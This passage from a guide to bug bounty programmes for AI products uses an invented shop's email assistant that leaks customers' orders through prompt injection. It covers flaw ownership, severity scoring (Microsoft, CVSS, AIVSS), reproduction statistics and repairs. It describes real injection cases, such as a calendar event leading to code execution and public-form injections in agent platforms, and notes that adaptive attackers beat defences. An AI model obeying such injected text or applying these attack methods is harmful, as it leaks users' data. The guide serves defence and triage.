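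### Dividing responsibility among suppliers

Once the user's responsibility is settled, the companies involved must still decide which of them is responsible for the flaw. A workable rule is to hold responsible whichever company controls the component that could have prevented the harm. For most prompt injections, that is the application maker, which decides what the model may read, which tools it can call and when a person must approve its actions.

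**The model supplier.** Microsoft tells researchers who test Copilot to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. This makes sense for a flaw in the model alone, but an injection usually combines a weakness in the model with access the application gave it. OpenAI may not accept such a report. Its safety bounty covers its own products. Its CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other failures of model behaviour, and OpenAI generally assigns no CVE to flaws on its servers.

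If the shop forwards a report to its model supplier and closes the ticket, the flaw may have no owner. The shop can ask whether the harm would still occur if the model had no tools. A model with no lookup tool cannot fetch anyone's order, so the leak belongs to the shop, which can narrow the tool's permissions whatever the supplier does. It should still send the supplier the example, which may help in training. But if the supplier's service mixed up two customers' conversations, the supplier would own the flaw.

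Many applications reach outside data through an MCP server, a program that offers a service's data and functions to a model. GitHub runs one that works with the user's credentials, and it accepts reports that the server returned data or performed an action that those credentials should not allow. If the server returns only permitted data and the model misuses it, GitHub treats the report as prompt injection. GitHub also does not enforce tool labels such as "read-only", so relying on them for security is the application maker's mistake.

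This division works for a single connector, but two connectors that are each secure can be dangerous together. In February 2026 the security firm LayerX reported that a calendar event could lead Claude Desktop Extensions to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. These add-ons connect Anthropic's desktop application to other software. The user had only asked Claude, in vague terms, to check recent events and deal with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model".

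The maker of the application that connects extensions is best placed to require approval before text from one can trigger another. The developer of a calendar extension cannot know what else a user has installed. Anthropic's position has some merit because users choose which extensions to install, but few would expect a calendar to be able to start programs. The shop's case is easy to decide because the shop itself connected the mailbox to the order database.

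Some companies sell platforms on which customers build their own agents. In a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot that ran in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". If a customer gives an agent access to the payroll and lets the public send the agent messages, Microsoft can reasonably say that the customer made the mistake.

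Platform makers have nevertheless fixed flaws discovered in customers' agents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two. In Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, a stranger could write instructions into a public sales-enquiry form and make the agent email out records of other potential customers. In the Microsoft case, an attacker could also use text in a form to have customer data sent to their own address. Microsoft supplied the public record for that flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, which places it in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, and not in any customer's agent.

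The two Microsoft decisions are compatible. Connecting a public form to an agent is an ordinary use of such a platform, and if the platform passes the form's text to the model as a trusted instruction, every customer who builds that way has the same problem. If a second customer following the platform's documentation would end up with the same flaw, the platform's maker should fix it.

### Microsoft's safety net

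Researchers often can't tell which company owns a flaw, and Microsoft's bounty programme now partly removes the need to. Tom Gallagher, who leads Microsoft's security response centre, announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) that any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable effect on Microsoft's online services could earn an award, even if the faulty code belonged to another company or was open source. By August 2026 Microsoft had received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 under the wider scope, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That is a small part of the more than $20 million it awarded in a year.

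Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, part of its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, now covers important as well as critical flaws in Microsoft's domains and cloud services. The flaw must allow an attacker to gain privileges, obtain information, run code remotely or impersonate someone. A report that falls outside the Copilot programme may still qualify under this policy, but for at most $5,000 rather than the Copilot programme's $30,000. A report about a customer's badly designed agent that leaks only that customer's data probably would not qualify, because the researcher must show an impact on a Microsoft-owned service.

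Microsoft sets stricter conditions for awards on flaws in other companies' software. A flaw qualifies only if the researcher has not reported it to the vendor and no other bounty programme covers it. Under the Copilot rules, researchers who find a flaw in an OpenAI model through Copilot should report it to OpenAI but, if the award conditions are read literally, doing so first could disqualify them from Microsoft's standard award. Microsoft also does not authorise anyone to test third parties' systems, and its safe harbour does not protect researchers from those parties' complaints.

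A small company can copy the useful part of this without paying for other companies' bugs. It can accept any report of harm that passes through its own product, work out for itself who owns the flaw, and promise that researchers won't lose anything if they report to the wrong company.

### A scope statement for the support assistant

The shop can now write down what its programme covers. Researchers need two test accounts to prove that one customer's data reaches another. Microsoft asks researchers to put "MSOBB" in the names of their test accounts where possible. It is better for the shop to issue the accounts in pairs and fill them with invented orders, so that nobody has to touch a real customer's data. The model's name and the release numbers below are placeholders.

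- **Assets.** The programme protects customers' names, addresses, orders and messages, the passwords and keys that the assistant uses, and the mail that the shop sends under its own name.
- **Tools.** The assistant can read the support mailbox, look up orders and send replies. Any other action that a researcher gets it to perform is in scope.
- **Data sources.** The assistant reads incoming email with its attachments, order records and the shop's help pages. The shop treats all email as untrusted, including email from verified customers. A report remains valid even if an employee opened the message or asked the assistant to read it.
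- **Qualifying effects.** Text from one person makes the assistant disclose another person's data, send mail to someone who did not write in, or put false information into replies to other customers.
- **Model versions.** The live assistant runs Model A, version 4.1, with system prompt release 12. The shop lists every change on this page with its date. Reports should give the time of each test and the version shown here that day. If the shop changes the model after a test, that alone does not invalidate the report.
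- **Test accounts.** On request, the shop supplies two customer accounts with invented orders. Researchers may send test mail only from these accounts and may try to obtain only their data. Anyone who sees a real customer's data must stop, keep no copy and report it at once.
- **Outside suppliers.** Researchers should report to the shop any harm that passes through the assistant, even if the cause may lie in the model or the mail connector. The shop will find the owner. It does not authorise tests of its suppliers' own systems, and its safe harbour does not bind those companies.
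- **Exclusions.** The bounty does not cover rude or mistaken replies that reach only the person who prompted them, system prompt text that contains no secrets, or injections that change only the wording of a reply to their own sender. Customers can report wrong advice with the "report this answer" button. Researchers who obtain dangerous instructions should describe the subject in one sentence, leave out the text and wait for a private contact.

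## Rating the severity of an AI vulnerability

Once the shop accepts the report about leaked orders, it has to decide how urgent the flaw is. A severity rating estimates how much harm a flaw could do and how easily, so that a company can decide what to fix first. A published rating scheme lets researchers and engineers argue about a rating in the same terms. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that Microsoft extended its scheme to AI in 2023 partly for this reason.

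Severity is only part of risk, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* distinguishes the two. The shop might sensibly fix a medium-severity flaw that criminals are already exploiting before a critical one that nobody can reach yet.

### Microsoft's ratings by effect

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the attack needs user interaction. If the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is critical when no interaction is needed and important when it is. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft lists the flaw as a "content-related issue" instead of giving it a severity. The same ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces an incorrect output. Red Hat also separates its top two levels by whether the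 attack needs user interaction.

In 2023, Microsoft distinguished less sharply between data theft and mere influence. It gave a higher severity to any manipulated response that other users saw directly or that fed into decisions about them. If a stranger's email made the shop's assistant quote false refund rules to other customers, the 2023 wording would cover it, but under the current table it would probably be a content issue. The shop has promised to accept such reports, so it can't copy Microsoft's current table unchanged. It could keep the older rule and rate them "important".

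Microsoft and Red Hat disagree about poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a model's training. Microsoft rates it critical if the model's output reaches other users or affects decisions about them, and low if it affects only the attacker. Red Hat rates poisoning through hostile fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as low, even though it can produce malicious output later.

Another group of Microsoft's ratings covers attackers who use the model itself to infer or extract information. These depend on how sensitive the information is:

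| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
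| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result, so a lucky guess about somebody's medical record doesn't count. Microsoft classes customer and payment data as highly confidential, unpublished source code as confidential, and both postcodes not tied to a person and real-time location data as general. A company with a consumer app should be cautious about classing location data the same way.

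The route of an attack can change its rating. Microsoft's table rates a flaw "important" at most if a researcher gets the model to repeat another customer's message, but "critical" if a zero-click injection makes a tool fetch the same message and send it out. The customer's loss is the same in both cases, although an agent that fetches messages on demand may give the attacker many more of them.

Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, but doesn't publish how much this affects the rating. An attack that works in 8 of 100 trials might therefore get a lower rating than the one in the table.

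The bounty platform Bugcrowd (2025) instead set a baseline priority for each type of flaw. Version 1.15 of its taxonomy, from March 2025, rated prompt injection P1, the top priority. The December 2023 version gave P2 to "excessive agency", where a model has more permissions or autonomy than intended. A type-based list is quick to use, but P1 is far too high for an injection that only changes the tone of a reply, so a triager would still have to adjust the baseline to fit the flaw's effects.

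### What CVSS captures

CVSS, the formula that GitLab uses, gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides its metrics into four groups. The base group describes qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users' environments. The threat group adjusts the score for current attacks, the environmental group adjusts it for a particular deployment, and the supplemental group adds context.

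A CVSS 4.0 score requires eleven base metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is, including whether a user must take part. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Three of these cover the vulnerable system, and three cover "subsequent" systems that the attacker reaches through it. Analysts record their choices in a short string, so anybody can check them. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* notes that many vendors and registries still publish scores under version 3.1, from 2019.

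CVSS suits the shop's leak fairly well, since the main harm is a loss of confidentiality. It works less well when an attack succeeds only some of the time. Its closest metric to a success rate is Attack Requirements, which Rapid7 (2023) describes as dependencies for the attack to succeed. That metric can only be "none" or "present", so an attack that works 8 times in 100 can get the same score as one that works 80 times in 100.

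Broad permissions are a growing concern. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, moved excessive agency from sixth to third in its 2026 list of language-model risks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems*. CVSS has no metric for autonomy, but it can record the result of too much access, because an assistant that can look up every order causes a larger loss of confidentiality than one that can look up only the sender's own. The shop can score this loss easily because it has a single assistant, but scoring is harder for a company selling a mail connector, since the same flaw might expose a newsletter list at one customer and a payroll at another. Each customer can correct the score using the environmental metrics, if someone there does the work.

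CVSS fails outright at rating harmful content. An assistant can explain how to grow a dangerous microbe without any system losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. All six impact metrics are then "none", so the score is zero. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS remains the right tool for many AI security findings, but that safety findings need scoring specific to the customer. Mozilla's 0DIN uses its own scale, which rates "content manipulation" as high severity. That category includes poisoning training data and getting a model to write code that harms end users.

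### OWASP's extra points for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. Huang (2026) announced the release of version 0.8 in March 2026. The calculation has two steps:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. Following the usual CVSS bands, a score of 9.0 or above is critical, 7.0 or above is high, 4.0 or above is medium and anything lower is low.

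OWASP justifies the uplift by arguing that an SQL injection is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The argument has some force, since an agent can carry out steps that an attacker would otherwise have to do by hand. But OWASP also tells assessors to count every system the agent can reach when they set the CVSS impacts, so the agent's tools raise the score twice, once in the base score and again in the uplift.

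A more serious problem is that the uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so minor flaws gain most. For an agent with a factor sum of 9, as in OWASP's own example of tool misuse, the uplift closes 87.3% of the gap if a demonstration exists and there are no defences. Any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is then rated critical, and when so many flaws are critical, the rating doesn't help a team decide which to fix first. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low under CVSS, but seven are critical and three high under AIVSS.

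A mitigation factor of 0.67 caps every score at 6.7, so an assessor who accepts a developer's word that the defences are strong will rate every critical flaw as medium. For this reason, OWASP sets the default factor to 1, and it calls the 0.67 floor provisional until organisations report data on how well mitigations work. It also warns against averaging scores or using decimal differences to rank flaws within the same severity band.

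It is unclear whether any bounty programme rates reports with AIVSS yet. OWASP co-published version 0.8 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and has mapped AIVSS and AIUC-1 onto each other for compliance work. In mid-2026, the security vendor Spektion described AIVSS as early-stage and CVSS as still the primary way to rate a CVE.

A companion that uses words instead of decimals may be more robust. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, a draft from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, classes an agent as a copilot, a specialist or a "prime mover". Assessors judge the agent's power to act, its exposure to a changing environment and its predictability, then look up its class in a table of 27 combinations. They do this once for the whole system and again after major changes, not for every report.

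### Rating the support assistant's leak

Microsoft's table gives the quickest answer. A stranger obtains another customer's data and nobody has to click, so the flaw is critical.

CVSS needs more decisions:

| Base metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The email arrives over the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The shop has no defence that the attacker must get round |
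| Attack Requirements | Present | The attack fails 92 times in 100 for reasons outside the attacker's control |
| Privileges Required | None | The sender needs no account |
| User Interaction | None | The assistant reads and answers mail automatically |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | The assistant can look up any customer's order |
| Integrity and availability, vulnerable system | None | No record changes and nothing stops working |
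| All three impacts, subsequent systems | None | The shop treats the mailbox, assistant and order lookup as one system |

The resulting string is CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which scores 8.2 (high). Triagers could dispute some of these choices. One who considered the exposure of a single customer's order details a limited loss would set confidentiality to "low", reducing the score to 6.3 (medium). One who ignored the failed attempts would set Attack Requirements to "none" and get 8.7.

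For AIVSS, the shop also has to score the assistant itself. The invented assistant handles each email afresh and keeps a log of its tool calls:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends replies without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and send, but has only three tools |
| Natural language | 1 | The text of an email directly drives its actions |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses only the email, order records and help pages |
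| Varying behaviour | 1 | The same email produces different results, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The log shows what it did but not why |
| Memory | 0 | It keeps nothing between emails |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot alter its own instructions or tools |

The factors add up to 4.5. The threat multiplier is 0.97 because the researcher has demonstrated the attack, and the mitigation factor is 1 because there is no effective defence. The uplift is (10 − 8.2) × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 0.79. Adding this to 8.2 gives a total that rounds to 9.0, just inside the critical band. If the shop had scored any one factor half a point lower, the total would have been 8.9 and the rating would have been high. CERT/CC's table is less sensitive here. If the shop rates the assistant's predictability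 as "uncertain", the assistant counts as a specialist whether its power to act is "capable" or "high leverage", and whether its environment is "isolated" or "connected".

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table gives the ratings for the original flaw and three variants. The scores use the inputs above, with only the changes described below.

| Version of the flaw | Microsoft | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS 0.8 |
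|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-click | Critical | 8.2, high | 9.0, critical |
| An employee must first open the email | Important | 6.0, medium | 7.7, high |
| The assistant can only read | Content issue, no severity | 2.3, low | 4.2, medium |
| An employee approves every reply | Important | 5.9, medium | 7.3, high |

**A click is required.** User Interaction becomes "passive", meaning the employee does something ordinary without knowingly helping the attack. Every scheme lowers the rating by one level. But opening mail is a support employee's job, so the click protects customers much less than the 2.2-point CVSS drop suggests. Attack Requirements also matters more now, because changing it from "present" to "none" raises this version's score to 7.1, which is high again, whereas the zero-click version is high either way.

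**The assistant can only read.** It writes summaries for staff and sends nothing. As long as it has no other way to pass data out of the shop, the stranger learns nothing, and the remaining harm is a misleading summary. In CVSS, the loss of confidentiality changes to none, the loss of integrity to low, and user interaction to passive, since an employee reads the summary. The total of the AIVSS factors drops to 2.5, because autonomy and tools fall to 0 and natural language to 0.5.

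A triager could argue that the summary is already corrupt before anyone reads it, and set User Interaction to "none" in CVSS. The CVSS score would then jump from 2.3 to 6.3, oddly higher than the 6.0 for a real leak of customer data that needs a click, and the AIVSS score would rise to 7.2.

**A human approves replies.** Approving a reply is a deliberate step, so User Interaction becomes "active", and the autonomy factor falls to 0. The shop could also claim approval as a partial mitigation, which would lower the AIVSS score to 6.1, but the same safeguard would then have reduced the score in three places. The last reduction is justified only if the shop has tested whether employees notice another customer's details in a draft. If they approve replies without reading them, the flaw is almost as severe as it was without approval.

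For a small programme, an effect-based table like Microsoft's is the best basis for the published rating, because researchers can predict the rating before they report and there are few inputs to dispute. The programme can also record a CVSS string for suppliers and customers who expect one. The ten AIVSS factors are more useful as a checklist for the repair than as a score. OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, a company should restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the underlying flaw.

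## Proving, deduplicating and fixing flaws that appear only some of the time

Before the shop acts on a critical rating, an engineer has to confirm that the leak is real. Five harmless replies to the researcher's email don't rule it out, because an attack that works 8% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of failing five times in a row.

### Why the same email gets different replies

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. One different word early in a reply changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two runs that begin alike may end differently, one in a call to the lookup tool and the other in a refusal. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but an engineer who does so only for a test is no longer testing the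 assistant with the settings customers use.

The text that the model reads can also differ between runs. The shop's assistant reads order records as well as mail, so an attack might work only when the targeted customer has an order in transit. An attack spread over several chat messages depends on every earlier reply. The shop may also have edited the system prompt since the researcher's test, or the supplier may have updated the model. Brown and Jaycox add that even closely related models in one family can respond to the same query in subtly different ways, so a test on a similar model can't confirm or rule out the flaw.

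Repetition deals with the randomness, but no number of repetitions will reproduce an attack on a configuration that no longer exists.

### What programmes accept as proof

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that the hijacking of a user's agent be reproducible at least 50% of the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, every issue in the programme must be consistently reproducible, and any victim accounts must be the researcher's own test accounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the highest rewards also depend on consistent reproduction.

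Microsoft's Copilot rules require a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version but set no percentage for this. Microsoft also asks researchers to describe the attack vector and include the conversation ID, which they get by typing a short command into the chat. It says only that these details speed up its assessment, but the ID presumably lets its staff find the original exchange instead of trying to recreate it. Google had the same need in 2024, when Brown and Jaycox planned to look for ways to collect such data without harming users' privacy.

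The "latest version" rule makes sense for installed software, where an update may already have removed the flaw. It is harder on a researcher whose attack stops working because the model changed a day after the report, since the attack may work again after the next change. The shop's scope statement already protects researchers in this situation.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The shop's leak has a success rate of 8%, so an attacker who sends 50 emails has about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.92^50) of getting somebody's order.

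| Success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 8% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The engineer can use the same formula to decide when to stop trying. An attack with an 8% success rate needs 36 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one with a 1% rate needs 299.

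### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. This is roughly true when a researcher sends one fixed email to an unchanged assistant that handles each message separately. It is false if the assistant retains earlier emails, if the model changes partway through the test, or if the software reuses a stored answer to an identical message.

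It also fails when the success rate varies widely between customers. Suppose half of all customers have an order in transit, and the attack works 16% of the time against them and never against anyone else. The average is still 8%, but an attacker who sends 50 emails aimed at one randomly chosen customer has only about a 50% chance of success, because half the customers aren't vulnerable.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred.

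In July 2026 Anthropic reported similar clustering for Claude Opus 5. An attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded when the model could reason before acting. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. The attacks varied, so the figures do not show how often a single email would succeed if it were sent repeatedly, but they are a good reason not to use a benchmark average in the formula.

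An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the email may do much better than the formula predicts, but one whose fifth email triggers an alarm will do worse.

### How much a small sample can tell

Eight successes in 100 attempts do not prove that the true rate is 8%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it still works when successes are rare. With *n* attempts, an observed rate *r* and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

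(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |

An attack that works two times in five can still produce five harmless replies in a row. A researcher who reports six successes in ten has not shown that the attack clears OpenAI's threshold. Showing that with reasonable confidence takes about 60 successes in 100.

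### For and against a fixed threshold

A 50% threshold makes triage easier. An attack that meets it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, so triage staff can quickly reject a report if all five fail. The threshold also gives researchers a reason to refine an attack before they submit it, which helps with the repair. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports OpenAI's view that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates its impact. OpenAI pays a bonus for high-quality reports in its security programme.

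The shop's leak would fail the test by a wide margin, even though an attacker could exploit it in an afternoon. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a May 2026 post on the personal blog tianpan.co, makes this objection with the example of an agent that handles a million tool calls a day, where an 8% success rate would mean 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That figure is much too high unless every call involves hostile text. The objection holds without it, because emails cost almost nothing to send and the attacker needs only one to work.

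A low success rate may also reflect how little time the researcher spent on the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a browser agent had met on real websites and replayed them unchanged against several agents. Some succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, but after an automated attacker adapted them to the agent, success rates reached as much as 95%. An attack that succeeds 8% of the time in a bounty report could succeed 60% of the time for a more patient attacker.

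OpenAI's announcement also gives no number of attempts, and a small number would make the results unreliable. If a programme required at least five successes in ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. A researcher who ran the weaker attack in three batches of ten and submitted only the best batch would pass about 75% of the time.

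The shop doesn't need a threshold to decide whether a report is valid. It can look up a reported reply in its own log, and one reply that sent a test customer's order to a stranger proves the leak is possible. How urgently the shop acts should depend on the success rate and on how easily an attacker can try again. A rate of 8% is more alarming when an attacker can retry by email than when each attempt needs a forged invoice and a phone call. OpenAI's rule is more defensible for a company that receives reports about many agents and cannot investigate every rare failure, but it will exclude some flaws that criminals could use.

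### What a report should record

The tianpan.co post asks for the exact input, the model version and configuration, the number of successes in at least 20 attempts, and a transcript of at least one complete success. This is a sensible minimum, although an 8% attack would produce no success at all in 19% of such batches. The shop should ask for a little more, mainly to stop researchers from choosing their best results:

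| Item | The researcher's entry for the leak |
|---|---|
| Input | The complete email, attached as a file |
| Configuration | Model A, version 4.1, with system prompt release 12 |
| Meaning of "success", fixed before testing | The assistant sends test customer B's order number to test customer A |
| Conditions | A new email thread each time, with customer B's order in transit |
| Attempts | 100, including every failure, with the time of each |
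| Result | 8 successes, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15% |
| Proof | The message IDs of all eight replies |

The order number matters because an assistant could make up a convincing order for a customer who has none, but it would be very unlikely to guess a long random number that the shop had put in a test account. Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude a similar kind of fabrication, in which the model only simulates running code.

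An engineer should start with the message IDs, then repeat the test under the listed conditions. If 36 attempts fail to reproduce the flaw, the engineer should check whether the configuration has changed before doubting the researcher. The true rate may also be nearer 4%, in which case 36 attempts in a row would fail almost a quarter of the time.

### When two reports describe one flaw

Suppose another researcher uses a completely different email to make the assistant leak an order. The new text is in an attachment, while the original was in the body of the message, and they share hardly any words. If the shop identifies duplicates by comparing wording, it will count two flaws, and anyone with a language model could produce a hundred more by rephrasing.

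Comparing root causes is better, but the company has to define them carefully. Every prompt injection ultimately has the same cause, which is that the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. A company that used this definition could pay for one injection and call all later ones duplicates. The root cause should instead be something the company can change. Two reports are then duplicates if the same change at a trust boundary would stop both attacks.

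Both emails rely on the assistant's permission to look up any customer's order. If the lookup tool returned only the sender's own orders, neither email could leak anything, so the later report is a duplicate. An email that makes the assistant send false refund rules to other customers is not a duplicate, because that restriction would not stop it.

The shop has to apply the test to the repair it ought to make, not the easiest one. If the shop only blocks the wording of the original email, the attachment still works, and the researcher who reports the attachment has shown that the repair failed. Any attack that gets past a finished repair should count as new. The shop should also keep both emails to use as tests, and the supplier may want them for training.

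This definition works because each attack ends in a tool call that the shop can trace to a permission. A jailbreak often ends without such a call, which is partly why Google finds jailbreaks hard to deduplicate.

Microsoft's Copilot programme typically pays nothing for patterns or categories of vulnerability for which Microsoft is already investigating a broad mitigation. This rule saves Microsoft from paying repeatedly while it works on a large repair, but researchers cannot see which patterns it covers. A small programme that adopts the rule should publish the list, or at least give the date it opened the internal ticket.

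### A filter, a retrained model or a smaller permission

The quickest repair, a filter that blocks the reported email, takes minutes to install, but the attachment still gets through. A general injection filter will catch more attacks, but it will also stop some legitimate mail. When Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to detect injections in web pages, even the model with the best overall score flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the job flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the page format. The rates for email may differ, but if the shop receives 1,000 legitimate emails a day, a rate of 14% would hold up 140 of them.

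Retraining deals with a whole class of attacks at once. The shop can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can move to a newer one. Under the automated attacker described earlier, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% with Opus 5, and the number of scenarios broken fell from 23 to 13. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the attacker used what it had learned from practising on earlier models to attack Opus 5. Extra checks on the text that tools return reduced Opus 5's figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

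Such improvements are real, but they have repeatedly looked better in fixed tests than against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

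A restriction on the lookup tool does not depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker cannot get past it by wording an email better. There is little research on such restrictions, but it is encouraging. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules outside the model. It reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence did no better, at 2.6%. They ran the test three times, on one small open model with one handmade attack template, and acknowledge that a stronger attack might do better.

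Ordinary code can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine configurations tested against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while an output check in application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The secrets in that test were planted in advance, which made them easy for code to recognise. The shop could similarly block any reply containing an order number that doesn't belong to the recipient, though a reply that described the order in words might still get through.

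Limits can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, and they can still leave gaps. Narisetty and colleagues cite another system, CaMeL, which let no injection succeed within its threat model but completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The shop's restriction would reduce task completion much less. However, it depends on the shop knowing who sent each email, and an attacker who can forge a customer's address would get that customer's orders. The shop should therefore restrict the lookup tool first, check senders properly, and treat the filter as a stopgap for the day or two this takes.

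### Checking that a repair worked

To check a fix, the shop should repeat the original test under the same conditions, with enough attempts that luck is unlikely to explain why the attack never succeeds. If the attack still worked 8% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of 36 failed attempts in a row. Since the true rate before the fix may have been as low as 4%, about 75 attempts would be safer.

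A clean run of that length shows only that the rate has probably fallen. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean attempts, which is quick for an email assistant but slow for an agent that spends half an hour on each task. When Anthropic tested new safeguards for its browser agent, it found that the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6% to 1.4%, using roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure.

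Suppose the shop changes the system prompt and the leak then appears in 1 of 100 attempts instead of 8. The improvement is probably real, since chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 3 or 4 times in 100. The new rate could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Even at 1%, an attacker who sent 300 emails would have a 95% chance of getting at least one order. For a zero-click leak of customer data, the shop should call this a mitigation and keep the report open until it has restricted the tool.

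But the researcher should not have to wait indefinitely. The tianpan.co post suggests setting AI teams a deadline for mitigating a flaw rather than for retraining the model, and telling the public how often the attack still succeeds rather than implying that it never does. A programme that pays part of its bounty when the fix ships could make that payment no later than the mitigation deadline.

### Turning reports into regression tests

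Engineers rerun a regression test after every change to check that an old fault has not come back. They should write two for the leak. The first calls the lookup tool directly with customer A's identity and asks for customer B's order. It involves no model and takes less than a second. If the call returns the order even once, somebody has broken the restriction.

The other test sends the researcher's email to the whole assistant many times, and the shop should run it whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change. Any success should raise an alarm if the tool restriction should make the leak impossible, but some successes are normal if the shop has only reduced the weakness. If the accepted success rate is 1%, the shop could raise an alarm at four or more successes in 100 attempts. This threshold would cause a false alarm in about 2% of runs and detect a return to an 8% success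 rate in about 96%.

The shop can build such tests from its emails by following the method in *BrowseSafe++*. Chen and colleagues kept each injection unchanged, replaced personal details on the surrounding page with invented ones, and paired every attacked page with a clean copy. The clean copies show whether a new filter also stops the assistant from answering ordinary customers.

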